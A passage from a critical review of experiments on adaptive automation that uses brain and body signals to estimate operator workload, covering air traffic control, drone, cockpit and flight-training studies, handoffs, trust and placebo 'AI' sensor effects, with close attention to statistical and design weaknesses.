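The Toulouse experiment used a more realistic task than NASA's and more participants than the Air Force's, but a weaker comparison. Aricò and colleagues had each of the 12 student controllers work two similar 15-minute scenarios, one with the adaptive display and one without, in varying order. Traffic was light for the first five minutes and heavy for the last five. They left the middle five minutes, when traffic built up, out of the analysis.

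The classifier averaged 75 per cent accuracy in the two three-minute calibration runs, with a standard deviation of 10 points between students. Aricò and colleagues calculated this figure by ten-fold cross-validation, and each two-second window shared 94 per cent of its data with the next. If windows from the same stretch fell into both the training and the test data, 75 per cent is too high. Aricò and colleagues give no accuracy for the live scenarios, but they report that the display adapted significantly more often in heavy traffic than in light (p = 0.04), so the trigger at least responded to something that changed with the traffic.

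The results were as follows:

| Outcome | With adaptation, compared with none | p |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction times at the interface | Faster | 0.045 |
| Self-rated workload | Lower, but not significantly | 0.068 |
| EEG workload estimate in heavy traffic | Lower | 0.04 |
| EEG workload estimate in light traffic | No difference | 0.95 |

Without adaptation, the EEG estimate was also higher in heavy traffic than in light (p = 0.03), but with adaptation the difference was not significant (p = 0.65). The workload rating may have diluted a real effect because it covered the whole 15 minutes, including the light traffic, when the display should have changed little.

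The paper reports seven main tests, four of which gave significant results, with p-values between 0.03 and 0.045. None of the four would remain significant under a strict correction for seven tests, which requires a p-value below about 0.007. The results point in a consistent direction, but each is weak evidence on its own.

The lower EEG estimate is also hard to interpret as evidence of relief, because the same estimate triggered the help. The help starts when a fluctuating estimate is unusually high, and an unusually high value tends to be followed by a lower one. Aricò and colleagues plot the estimate over time for one student and point out that it fell after the display adapted, but some of that fall would have happened without the help. Clearing aircraft off the screen also changes what the controller looks at and how much they move, and either can alter the EEG whether or not the work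 gets easier.

The reaction times avoid this problem because they don't come from the EEG. But the experiment had no yoked, random or constant condition, so they can't show that the timing of the help mattered. An aircraft is easier to find and click on when fewer are on the screen, and that would also be true if the display hid irrelevant traffic all the time. Aricò and colleagues argue that permanent help could reduce workload too far and endanger safety. That may be right, but their experiment did not test it. Honeywell's experiment with simulated soldiers had the same gap.

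More importantly, the experiment did not measure what controllers missed because the software had hidden it. The performance score was the average of seven durations, such as how long a controller took to pass an aircraft to the next sector, display a route or change a flight level. Each one starts with an action the controller chose to take. If the software hides an aircraft the controller should have been watching, there is no click to time, so the score can't get worse. Aricò and colleagues did not report how often controllers overlooked a filtered alert, spotted a conflict late or let aircraft get too close together.

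The display still shows any aircraft due to cross the sector, which limits the danger as long as flights follow their plans. The risk is that a flight departs from its plan, such as when a pilot turns to avoid a storm. A test of the display would need to include a few aircraft that start out irrelevant and then head for the sector, and compare how soon controllers notice them with and without the filter.

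### Recent systems

Newer experiments have better headsets and language models, but their experimental controls are no stronger. In *AdaptiveCoPilot*, Wen, Middleton and colleagues (2025) built an assistant for the preflight checklist of a Black Hawk helicopter in virtual reality. Classifiers use fNIRS readings of blood oxygen to label the pilot's working memory, attention and perception as underloaded, optimal or overloaded. A language model, Microsoft's Phi-3, receives these labels, the current task and where the pilot is looking. It selects how much detail to include in the next instruction and whether to give it as text, speech or a virtual hand that points at the right switch.

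Eight licensed pilots did the checklist's nine procedures in three conditions: with this assistant, with instructions in a randomly chosen form, and with only the checklist and an error display. The random condition improves on many earlier studies, but it randomised the form of the guidance and not its timing. In both guided conditions, an instruction appeared once ten seconds had passed since the pilot's last correct action. The experiment therefore tests whether the brain signals helped to choose the right form of instruction.

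| Outcome | Compared with random form | Compared with no guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory rated optimal | More often | More often |
| Attention rated optimal | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Perception rated optimal | Less often | More often |
| Errors | No significant difference | More errors |
| Completion time | No significant difference | No significant difference |

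The abstract reports shorter completion times with the adaptive assistant, but the differences were not significant (p = 0.40 against random guidance and 0.30 against none). Pilots made about a third fewer errors without guidance than with the adaptive assistant, which is the most important result because the tool is meant to prevent checklist mistakes. Wen and colleagues suggest that the tips made pilots complacent, while the bare checklist forced them to concentrate.

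The favourable results come from the classifiers that controlled the guidance, as with the EEG estimate in Toulouse. These results also look far more certain than they are. The classifiers gave a new label ten times a second, based on the last ten seconds of data, so successive labels shared about 99 per cent of their data. The analysis produced test statistics above 30 from eight pilots, two of whom had some unusable recordings. Such high values are only plausible if the analysis treated thousands of overlapping labels as almost independent.

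One pilot said in an interview that "the system knew exactly when to give me the next step", but the timing followed the same ten-second rule in the random condition. People can sincerely feel that a system is responding to them when the part they are praising doesn't adapt at all, so an experiment needs a convincing sham condition.

In *Prototyping and Evaluating a Real-time Neuro-Adaptive Virtual Reality Flight Training System*, Van Weelden, Prinsen and colleagues (2025) used EEG to set the difficulty of flight training. Fifteen pilots from the Royal Netherlands Air Force, half of them with no more than 35 hours of flying experience, practised slowing down or turning a simulated training aircraft. The five levels ranged from clear weather, through mist and fog, to a sloping bank of cloud that looks like the horizon. After each two-minute trial, a classifier labelled the pilot's workload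 as high or low, and the next trial was one level easier if it was high and one level harder if it was low. Each pilot also did five trials in a fixed order, from easiest to hardest.

Workload, engagement, simulator sickness and flying accuracy did not differ significantly between the two versions, probably because the classifier worked poorly. Van Weelden and colleagues had trained it on six other pilots, whose workload they raised with a listening task, and then used it on new people whose workload they raised by reducing visibility. For five of the 15 pilots in the adaptive condition, its output never changed, so they followed a fixed order too. A pilot always labelled "low" would get levels 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5, and one always labelled "high" would get 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what training would do with a workload estimate that worked.

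It also measured performance during practice. Harder practice can lower scores during training and still leave people better prepared, so evaluating a training system requires testing everyone on the same flight afterwards.

None of the pilots noticed that the adaptive version was responding to them. After the experimenters explained it, ten of the 15 said they preferred it, and one liked not knowing what would come next. An unpredictable order would have that appeal even if it weren't based on EEG. Van Weelden and colleagues recommend adding a sham condition, in which the order looks adaptive but is fixed or random.

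### Triggers that are wrong on purpose

Real estimates contain errors, so designers need to know how performance changes as those errors increase. An experiment could test this directly by feeding false alarms and misses into a working system at chosen rates. None of the experiments above did this. The closest is NASA's reversed rule, which used a real signal but consistently did the opposite of what the designers intended.

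Under that rule, the adaptive group lost all of its advantage over the students on borrowed and random schedules. It counted tones about as badly as they did, and its workload rating was about the same, if the estimate in the mid-80s is right. A systematically wrong trigger did roughly as much harm as one unrelated to the operator's workload. That is reassuring only for tasks like this one, where a few seconds of unwanted manual tracking have no lasting consequences and a circle that has drifted off its cross is easy to see.

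Reversing the rule also changes the timing of every switch, whereas a real classifier gets only some wrong. Operators might cope well with a trigger that is wrong one time in ten but badly with one that is wrong half the time, or they might stop paying attention to its changes at a much lower error rate than half. A single reversed condition can't show the error rate at which performance starts to suffer.

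In the Air Force experiment, help given at random times did not change the number of missed releases, but operators mistakenly marked 7 per cent of the decoys, compared with 2 per cent when they had no help, a significant difference (p = 0.0035). With well-timed help, the figure was 5 per cent, which was not significantly different from either. The counts are small, and Russell had expected well-timed help to reduce these errors. Still, the result is some evidence that badly timed help may do harm.

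### Where timing mattered

Well-timed help worked better than badly timed help in NASA's tracking task and in the drone experiments. Timing made no clear difference in Bailey's set of three tasks, and it is impossible to tell whether it mattered in the Toulouse and Honeywell experiments. The flight training and checklist studies varied the difficulty or the form of guidance and found no benefit on any measure independent of the brain signals.

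In each successful experiment, the help affected the task that was causing most of the load, and it was useful at some moments and nearly useless at others. Good timing adds little when the automated task is only one of several, or when the help is about equally useful at any time. This pattern rests on a handful of experiments and is partly a guess, but designers can check it easily. Before fitting any sensors, they can switch the help on by hand at the best and worst moments and see whether performance differs. If it doesn't, using measured strain to time the help won't improve performance, however accurate the measurement.

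The drone results also depend on how often the operator was overloaded. Hard images took up much of each hard trial, so many of the network's alarms were bound to be correct. If the same network had a sensitivity and a specificity of 69.5 per cent in a job where operators are overloaded 5 per cent of the time, only about 11 per cent of its alarms would be correct, and most of its help would be timed no better than at random.

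An experiment with 18 people per group will usually detect only a difference of nearly one standard deviation or more, which is large for psychology. Bailey's null result therefore does not rule out a worthwhile benefit. Small studies that do find a significant effect tend to overestimate its size, because a smaller effect would not have reached significance. NASA's 24-point difference on the workload scale may therefore be too high, especially as the closest thing to a replication found a difference of fewer than five points.

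The sessions were also short. NASA's trials lasted 16 minutes, those in Toulouse 15, and the Dutch pilots flew for two minutes at a time. Participants hardly had time to get tired or bored, or to learn what the system would do. An operator who has worked with adaptive help for months may come to count on it, and might take on more traffic because the display has always helped before. Experiments that last an afternoon can't detect that change, whichever control group they include.

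## Experiments on situation awareness and handoffs

Most experiments on adaptive automation measure how well people perform while the system is helping them. Someone can perform well with that help and still know too little about the situation to take over when the automation fails or hands a task back. Researchers have to measure situation awareness to detect this problem, and no method measures it completely.

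### How to find out what an operator knows

| Method | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing the task | Answers to questions while the display is hidden | Whatever the questions leave out |
| Probes during the task | Answers given, or changes noticed, while work goes on | Things operators know but are too busy to report |
| Self-ratings | How aware people feel | What they have missed without realising it |
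| Gaze | Where people look, how often and for how long | Whether they take in what they see |

Freezing a simulation to question operators gives the most direct evidence of situation awareness, because software can check each answer against the simulation's true state. But the value of that evidence depends heavily on the questions. When Vogl and colleagues froze the MATB flight simulation, they asked their US Army aviators about the pattern of warning lights (perception), which tasks had been automated in the previous round (comprehension) and how many seconds remained until the next workload prompt (projection). The prompts came every 30 seconds, so the last question tests whether aviators know the experiment's timetable more than whether they can anticipate events in a flight.

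People's ratings of their own situation awareness can stay flat while what they know changes. In a common questionnaire, the Situational Awareness Rating Technique (SART), people rate the demands on their attention, how much attention they have to spare, and how well they understand the situation. In the Army study, average ratings of understanding stayed between 4.2 and 4.5 on a seven-point scale, while tested comprehension ranged from 0.57 to 0.85 out of 1. The usual SART total also subtracts demand, so it tends to fall when workload rises, even if the person knows no less.

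Researchers can use gaze to assess situation awareness without asking the operator questions, but the same gaze pattern can have opposite explanations. A pilot who glances often at a fuel gauge may be monitoring it well or may have lost track of it.

### Why adaptation might protect awareness, or damage it

People who mostly watch automation tend to lose touch with the task and respond badly when the automation fails, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reviews the evidence. Wickens and Kessel found that operators removed from control reacted more slowly and less accurately. Endsley and Rodgers found that air traffic controllers who only watched recorded traffic were poor at spotting conflicts in it. Carmody and Gluckman found that people lost much of their understanding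 of complex tasks at higher levels of automation.

Attention explains some of this. In an early experiment led by Raja Parasuraman, people detected more than 70 per cent of engine faults when they did the checking themselves. They detected far fewer when automation did the checking while they did two other tasks by hand, but not when their only job was to supervise the automation. Spare time doesn't guarantee attention, though. Casner and Schooler found that airline pilots in a simulator used the time automation freed to think about unrelated things instead of planning ahead.

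Adaptive automation that gives people manual work from time to time should keep them familiar with the task and help them recover faster when the automation fails. But the older experiments only compare automated work with manual work. They show that long stretches of watching do harm, but they don't show that measuring the operator's workload is the best way to decide when to hand work back. Scheduled periods of manual work might be as effective.

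The argument against adaptive automation is that operators have to notice and understand each change it makes. Gouraud and colleagues describe an airliner that crashed at Mont Sainte-Odile in France after its pilots selected the wrong units for the descent, which made it far steeper than they intended. The unit appeared on the selection button but not on the display. Those pilots had chosen the mode themselves, but an adaptive system can change modes without being asked. Some designs also remove information, as the Toulouse display did with aircraft.

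### Help for people who miss changes

Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, used operators' awareness to trigger the automation. Sixteen young adults ran five-minute reconnaissance missions with a drone and a robot ground vehicle. They identified targets from the drone, steered the ground vehicle past obstacles, answered radio messages and watched a map. Eight times in each mission, an icon on the map jumped two squares, and participants had to press the space bar if they noticed.

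In a preliminary experiment without automation, people noticed 35 per cent of the jumps that happened while they were working with the drone. They noticed only 13 per cent when the ground vehicle's status bar started flashing at the same moment.

In the main experiment, software could take over target identification halfway through the mission. It always did so in the static condition, but in the adaptive condition it did so only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the first four jumps. Participants also answered yes-or-no questions over the radio, such as whether there were enemy troops in a given sector.

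| | No automation | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps noticed in the second half | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions answered correctly in the second half | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating out of 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Automation clearly helped. People noticed more jumps and had a lower workload with adaptive automation than with static automation, but they did not do significantly better on the questions. Parasuraman and colleagues conclude that giving help according to each person's performance has a benefit of its own.

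Their own figures make that hard to accept. The trigger fired in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, and in those people got the same help at the same moment as in the static condition. The help differed only in the other four missions, where people got none. Even if everyone in those four had noticed every jump, the average would have risen by less than four points, but it rose by 15. The result also held when the researchers left out the people who had got no help. The difference must therefore come from chance or from some other difference between the conditions.

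Parasuraman and colleagues also point out that adaptive help evened out participants' performance. The three participants who did well enough to go without help in the first low-load missions noticed far more jumps than the other 13 in the first half, but about the same number in the second. Some of this narrowing would have happened without adaptive help, because a score based on only four jumps depends heavily on luck.

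The scores for the radio questions are odd too. People would get half of them right by guessing, but those without automation got only 30 per cent. Many questions probably went unanswered and counted as wrong. If so, the automation may have given people time to reply without improving their knowledge of the battlefield.

The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that when software takes over a demanding task, it frees the operator's attention for the rest of the display. It doesn't test how well operators take the task back, because the software kept it until the mission ended.

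### Giving work back to controllers who drift off

Di Flumeri and colleagues tested a system that reduced automation when operators' vigilance fell. Fourteen professional Italian controllers supervised simulated traffic at Munich airport, with about 100 aircraft in each 45-minute run. Automation did nearly everything, and the controllers were to step in only if aircraft risked getting too close together. In one run, the automation stayed at its highest level. In the other, the system checked an EEG vigilance score every five minutes, lowered the automation if the score had been mostly low, and raised it again once the score recovered.

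| | High automation throughout | Adaptive | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average vigilance score, from 0 to 1 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.002 |
| Time classified as low vigilance | 60% | 39% | 0.002 |
| Fall in score from first to last five minutes | 50% | 21% | Not tested |
| Eye fixations per second | 4.6 | 4.3 | 0.03 |
| Workload rating | 38 | 43 | Not significant |

Controllers also looked at new aircraft slightly sooner in the adaptive run (p = 0.045). They reported fewer stray thoughts, but not significantly fewer.

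The main result depends on the score that controlled the automation. Di Flumeri and colleagues trained the classifier on a 15-minute run for each controller. They labelled the first five minutes, which included two questions about the traffic, as vigilant and the last five as not vigilant. The classifier may therefore have learned slow drift in the signal instead of vigilance. Drift alone wouldn't favour the adaptive run, because the order of the runs was random. Movement might favour it, because controllers had to accept aircraft and issue more commands by mouse at the lower level of automation. The classifier used fast frontal brain activity, and muscle tension can produce a similar signal.

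The gaze results are also unclear. Di Flumeri and colleagues interpret fewer fixations as a sign that controllers were looking more carefully, but they could have interpreted more fixations as more active monitoring. Controllers may have looked at new aircraft earlier partly because of the display. At the lower level, it highlighted any aircraft that had flown 1.5 nautical miles without the controller looking at it. That takes about 22 seconds at 250 knots, so the highlighting would shorten only the longest delays, but shortening a few of those can still lower the average.

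The lower level also enlarged the sector and put questions about the traffic on the screen. Either of these could keep a controller awake on its own, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of manual control. It also didn't include a run in which the level changed at random times, which Di Flumeri and colleagues recommend for future work. They expect random changes to help too, but less.

The paper's abstract lists performance among the measures that confirm the benefit, but in the discussion Di Flumeri and colleagues explain that they couldn't measure performance because full automation leaves the controller with nothing to do. They could have made the automation fail at the end of both runs and timed the recovery, which is what the system is meant to improve.

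A failure test is even more important because the system stops resolving conflicts between aircraft just when it estimates that the controller is least alert. At the high level of automation, the software resolves these conflicts by itself, while at the lower level it highlights aircraft that it predicts will conflict within 60 seconds and leaves the controller to act. The system could instead return routine work to the controller, such as accepting aircraft into the sector, and keep resolving conflicts automatically.

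Because reviews happen only every five minutes, a controller whose attention drifts may go almost five minutes without any response, and a wrong decision stays in place for at least five minutes.

### What a switch costs

Rowan (2023), in *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences*, studied the moment of transfer. Rowan, a US Army officer at the Naval Postgraduate School, ran three studies with 40 people each, most of them military officers studying there. All three studies used a version of the MATB. The first varied the task load, and the second compared manual with automatic tracking. Only the third changed the automation during a run. Its participants worked for 20 minutes, and every five minutes the software changed the task load, the tracking mode or both.

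These changes were triggered by the clock rather than by participants' strain, so the study can't show whether adaptation is well timed, but it can show how a switch affects workload. Pupils were larger in the 30 seconds after a change than in the 30 seconds before it, and workload ratings also differed significantly between the two periods. Rowan concludes that a switch adds to workload for up to half a minute, even when it brings help. The task load could change at the same time, so some of the effect may come from the new conditions.

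Performance did not change measurably around the switches. Rowan suggests that the software recorded scores too coarsely to show a change, but it recorded them every five seconds, often enough to show a 30-second dip. Participants seem to have compensated for the switches by working harder, which operators already at their limit might not be able to do.

If a system estimates workload from pupil size, pupil dilation after one switch could trigger another. Ignoring the signal for 30 seconds after each switch would prevent this, but the system could not detect a real overload during that time.

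In the second study, six participants misread whether tracking was manual or automatic. Rowan then improved the training, but in the third study 15 people still failed to notice at once that tracking was automatic, despite six visible or audible cues. They presumably kept steering when they no longer needed to, which wastes effort but does little damage, whereas missing a switch back to manual would leave nobody steering.

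Rowan also argues that awareness drops at each switch, but the evidence is indirect. Participants rated their awareness only once, with SART after the run, and those who reported higher workload reported lower awareness. Since workload rose after a switch, Rowan infers that awareness fell. But a correlation across participants over 20 minutes can't show how one person's awareness changes in 30 seconds, and SART's demand items could produce much of the correlation.

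Participants who had most recently tracked by hand did rate their awareness higher, which fits the argument for keeping people involved, although this too is only a self-rating.

### Asking first, and explaining why

If a switch causes problems because it surprises the operator, asking first or explaining the reason might help. Vogl and colleagues tested both with 24 Army aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours. Each completed four ten-minute blocks of the MATB, tracking a target, managing fuel, answering radio calls and responding to warning lights.

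With forced handoffs, the system took over tasks and returned them automatically. With voluntary handoffs, the pilot decided. The system lit a switch red to suggest automating a task, or green to suggest taking it back. In the transparent blocks, an extra panel showed the estimated workload and the thresholds, and let pilots adjust some of the system's rules. In the opaque blocks, pilots saw only the switches.

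The researchers had modelled the workload of 192 task combinations in advance, and the software looked up the value for the current combination instead of relying on sensors. It could also project workload five seconds ahead because it had the scenario file. The study is therefore about how to transfer control once workload has been estimated, and it provides no evidence about what happens when a system misreads a pilot's physiological signals.

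Vogl and colleagues reversed the signs of the performance scores they published, so that higher numbers meant more workload. The table uses the original signs, so higher is better in every row except the last.

| | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Comprehension | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
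| Projection | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning-light score | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Radio score | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
| Workload rating out of 100 | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |

Voluntary handoffs had the clearest effect. They raised average comprehension from 0.64 to 0.84 (p < 0.001) and improved the radio scores. They also lowered perception from 0.64 to 0.56 (p = 0.02), a drop that Vogl and colleagues leave out of their summary.

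The gain in comprehension may be narrower than it sounds. The example they give of a comprehension question is which tasks had been automated in the previous round, and pilots who operate the switch themselves have an obvious reason to remember that. Knowing who is doing what is valuable, and 15 of Rowan's participants lacked that knowledge for a time, but it isn't the same as understanding the state of the flight.

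Pilots also didn't get the same help under forced and voluntary handoffs. The standard deviation of modelled workload across pilots was about 1.4 when handoffs were forced and about 8.4 when they were voluntary, presumably because some pilots kept tasks that the system would have taken. A yoked control would separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting different help.

Asking pilots whether to switch did not noticeably raise their workload ratings, whereas the button in Bailey's experiment did. One likely reason is that the system suggested when to switch, so pilots only had to agree or refuse. The help also didn't expire after ten seconds.

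The findings on transparency are much less certain, because several of Vogl and colleagues' conclusions contradict their published averages. They conclude that transparent displays raised workload (p = 0.002), worsened multitasking and monitoring, and weakened projection. They recommend opaque displays for demanding flying, with explanations only in training or on request. But the averages show better multitasking and monitoring, and much better projection, with the transparent display. Only comprehension was better with the opaque one. Swapping the column labels would not fix this, because the comprehension averages would then contradict the conclusions. The researchers may have overlooked the reversed signs when they interpreted the results.

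The pilots' ratings don't support higher workload either, since they did not differ significantly between the displays, whether pilots gave them every 30 seconds or after each block. The result with p = 0.002 comes from a test that combined ten measures. Vogl and colleagues describe it as a test of seven components at once, but the degrees of freedom they report, 1 and 23, are those of a test on a single score. It is unclear how they formed that score or whether a higher value means more workload.

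This experiment is not a good reason to remove explanations from a cockpit, although an extra panel could still distract a busy pilot by adding one more thing to scan.

### Whether looking away is trust

Vogl and colleagues also report that voluntary handoffs increased trust (p = 0.002), again based on a combined test of several measures. Only one measure differed significantly on its own. Pilots spent about 13 per cent of their looking time on the fuel task while it was automated if they had agreed to the handoff, and about 26 per cent if the system had forced it (p = 0.049). Answers to a trust questionnaire did not differ significantly.

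The researchers interpret less looking as more trust, and they call that trust well calibrated, meaning that it matches the system's reliability. But they had set the automation to score only about 80 per cent on the fuel task, roughly as well as a novice, and a pilot with well-calibrated trust would keep checking automation like that. Less checking could equally be complacency, which also appeared in Parasuraman's early experiment when people had other tasks to do.

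Forced handoffs could make pilots look at a task more even if they trust the automation no less. A pilot whose fuel task has just changed hands without warning needs to look at it to find out what happened. Pilots who can choose when to hand over a task will also tend to do so when they want to look elsewhere.

In the study's analysis of awareness, returning often to the fuel task counts as good monitoring, but in its analysis of trust, time spent looking at the same task while it is automated counts as distrust. A careful pilot who kept checking the automated tanks could therefore score well on awareness and badly on trust.

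Healthy trust differs from complacency in whether the pilot notices the automation's errors. The simulation could test this because it gave pilots cues to those errors, such as static when the automation set the wrong radio channel. Vogl and colleagues do not report how many of these errors the pilots caught.

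## Experiments on trust and over-reliance

An operator can over-trust an adaptive system by wrongly believing that its automation does its task well, that it measures their strain correctly, or that it will help whenever they struggle. People can hold one of these beliefs without the others. For example, an air traffic controller may rightly trust the software that resolves conflicts between aircraft but doubt the EEG used to decide when to switch it on.

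Each belief leads to a different mistake. Operators who overrate the automation stop checking its work, which may be why the US Army pilots looked less at the fuel task after agreeing to hand it over. Operators who overrate the sensors may trust a reading over their own sense of how they are coping. Operators who expect the automation to step in when they are overloaded may take on more work or stop tracking how much they already have. An ordinary autopilot doesn't respond to the pilot's state, so pilots have no reason to expect this help from it.

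### Acting on alarms and relaxing without them

Compliance means acting when an alarm sounds, and reliance means relaxing when it doesn't. Wickens and Colcombe (2007) explain in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* that false alarms mainly weaken compliance, because people learn that an alarm often means nothing. Misses mainly weaken reliance, because people learn to keep checking for themselves. In an adaptive system, operators comply by accepting a suggested handoff or leaving a forced one in place. They rely on the system by not monitoring their own load as long as the system reports no problem.

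Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots keep a cursor on target with a joystick while watching a small traffic display for aircraft that would pass within three miles. They were helped by an alert that was right about three-quarters of the time. In the first experiment, the basic alert gave 10 false alarms and 10 misses for every 80 aircraft. In the second, a lower alert threshold changed that to 16 false alarms and 4 misses. The pilots complied with the alert less when there were more false alarms, but they tracked better and judged conflicts more accurately. Fewer misses presumably let them ignore the traffic display until an alert came.

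That result may not hold for overload alarms. About half the aircraft in the experiments were real conflicts, so even with the lower threshold, 42 of 58 alerts were correct. In the worked example of a shift with 5 per cent overload, only 38 of 220 alarms are correct. Schuler and Yang, in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, also cite contrary evidence from an experiment by Dixon and colleagues, in which false alarms damaged performance more than misses did.

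### How poor an aid people will follow

Wickens and Dixon combined the results of many experiments to estimate how reliable a diagnostic aid must be to be worth using. Schuler and Yang give their figure as 70 per cent, and Wickens and Colcombe give it as about 75 per cent. Below that level, people may keep relying on the aid even though they would do better to ignore it.

The figure applies to aids that detect events such as conflicts or faults, which operators can often check for themselves. It doesn't transfer directly to rare events, because when overload is rare, a monitor that never reports it can easily exceed the figure. Wickens and Colcombe also express the threshold as a measure of how well the aid separates events from non-events. On that measure, it corresponds to a sensitivity and a specificity of about 75 per cent each.

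The Toulouse classifier was borderline by this standard, with 75 per cent accuracy in calibration, and the Air Force network fell short, with 69.5 per cent in live use. The drone operators still did better with the network's help than without it. The system slowed the drone by itself, so they had no advice to follow or ignore, and an unnecessary slowdown did little harm. The threshold is therefore a better guide for systems that suggest a handoff than for those that make harmless changes on their own.

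People's dependence on an aid also changes with practice. Schuler and Yang had 41 students do 100 ten-second trials with a simulated drone. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle centred, and could switch to another screen to look for a person in four photographs. An aid reported whether the photographs showed anyone. It was right in 80 trials, gave 9 false alarms and missed 11 of the 32 people.

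| | First 25 trials | Last 25 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms acted on without looking at the photographs | 29% | 54% |
| Trials without an alarm that students accepted without looking | 44% | 65% |
| Students who almost always accepted the absence of an alarm without looking | 8 | 20 |
| Average tracking score | 156 | 202 |
| Average detection score | 102 | 99 |

By looking less often, the students in this game gained more points from tracking than they lost from detection. But anyone who relied completely on the aid would have missed a third of the people. That miss rate is acceptable when each miss loses a few points, but far too high when a miss could mean a collision.

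The students saw their score after every trial, so they could learn how good the aid was. Operators rarely get such feedback on an estimate of their strain. If the display changes and they cope well afterwards, they can't tell whether the help worked or they never needed it. Experience may therefore do little to correct over-trust in the sensors.

### Believing in sensors that do nothing

Some researchers have studied this faith by telling people that a system senses their strain when it doesn't, much as medical trials use sugar pills. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) had people solve word puzzles online. They told some participants that an AI was reading their heart rate and facial expressions through the webcam and adjusting the difficulty to suit their stress, although no system was adapting the puzzles.

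The first experiment compared separate groups, with 255 people in the analysis. Afterwards, on a scale from 5 to 35, people in the webcam group gave the system an average of 19.1 for adapting to their stress, compared with 15.1 from people who knew they had no adaptive system. The webcam group was therefore more inclined to believe in the adaptation, but its average was just below the midpoint. People in that group did not expect to do significantly better than the group without adaptation.

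In their second experiment, the same people worked with and without the sham, and the effect on expectations was clearer. Three other teams have used this design with more elaborate props:

- Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do*, attached electrodes to people's fingers and told them that an AI was adapting the pace of a letter-recognition task to their stress.
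- Von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, had students rest a hand on a dummy sensor that supposedly used heart rate, blood oxygen and sweat to improve a computer mouse.
- Villa, Kosch and colleagues (2023), in *The placebo effect of human augmentation*, fitted people with EEG caps. They described an AI that used brain activity to tune inaudible sounds, which would sharpen the wearer's thinking in a card game.

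| | People analysed | Expected result, sham on | Expected result, sham off | Actual result, sham on | Actual result, sham off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosch and colleagues, puzzles solved | 75 | 61% | 53% | 61% | 61% |
| Kloft and colleagues, letters identified | 64 | 71% | 65% | 90% | 89% |
| Von Felten and colleagues, mouse | 28 | 5.6 out of 7 | 3.6 out of 7 | 5.60 bits per second | 5.54 bits per second |
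| Villa and colleagues, card game | 27 | 480 points | 347 points | Rigged game | Rigged game |

(The estimates in Kloft's experiment average those from before and after the task, and the actual results leave out six people.)

Expectations rose in all four experiments, while performance hardly changed. In Kosch's experiment, people on average estimated their performance with the sham accurately but underestimated how well they would do without it. If operators make the same mistake, they may lose confidence when the sensors fail, even though they can still do the job well.

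People can keep this belief after using the system. Participants in both Kosch's and Villa's studies still rated their performance as better with the sham after trying both versions. Some of von Felten's students called the ordinary mouse "smoother" or "faster" when they thought AI was helping, and none suspected a deception even when asked directly. Their comments resemble those of the helicopter pilot who praised the timing of instructions that followed a fixed rule.

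Kloft and colleagues found that people performed slightly better with the sham system on, answering 7 milliseconds faster and 0.7 percentage points more accurately. The improvement did not depend on whether people said they had believed in the system, which is odd for a placebo effect, but they answered that question after learning of the deception. The analysis of reaction times also accounted for differences in people's overall speed but not for differences in how the sham affected their speed, which can make a small effect look more certain than it is.

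None of the four experiments found a significant change in reported workload. In Kosch's second experiment, the average rating was 5 points higher with the sham (p = 0.07). Belief alone doesn't seem to lower workload ratings reliably, which is mildly reassuring about studies in which real adaptive help lowered them.

These experiments show that people readily believe a system can sense their strain. The experiments provide much less evidence about over-reliance, because the sham systems did not take over any tasks that participants could have stopped checking.

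### False readings of one's own state

An operator might notice a wrong strain estimate because it doesn't match how they feel. Unfortunately, the reading can change how they feel.

In *On Being Told How We Feel* (2018), 64 people received feedback based on their skin conductance. Some saw it labelled as a measure of being "alert and engaged", others as a measure of being "stressed", and the rest saw no label. The labels significantly affected how people judged their own emotions. Participants described ways of testing the system but still deferred to it. Some overrode their own judgement because they thought the sensor could detect feelings they couldn't.

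False feedback can also affect physical sensations. In *Exposure to false cardiac feedback alters pain perception and anticipatory cardiac frequency* (Parrotta, Bach and colleagues, 2026), 34 people listened to heartbeats for a minute before receiving an electric shock. The heartbeats matched the person's real heart rate or were faster or slower. People rated identical shocks as more intense after the fast heartbeats than after the slow ones (p = 0.002), a difference of just over half a standard deviation. Slow heartbeats made no significant difference compared with accurate ones. The effects were much weaker in a second group, who heard unrelated tones instead of heartbeats. This suggests that people were responding to what they took to be their own heartbeat and not just to a fast rhythm.

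Iodice and colleagues found the same asymmetry in an experiment on exercise. According to the review *Predictive Processing in Sport and Exercise Science*, cyclists felt they were working harder when they heard a falsely fast heart rate, but a falsely slow one did not make the effort feel easier. If strain at work behaves similarly, a false alarm could make a coping operator feel strained, while a miss would be less likely to make an overloaded operator feel fine. It may well not, because tracking aircraft is very different from cycling or waiting for a shock.

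The hearts of Parrotta's participants also beat slightly slower while they heard the false fast heartbeats, as often happens when people expect something unpleasant. A display that shows operators their strain could therefore disturb the signal it depends on, even if it leaves their tasks unchanged.

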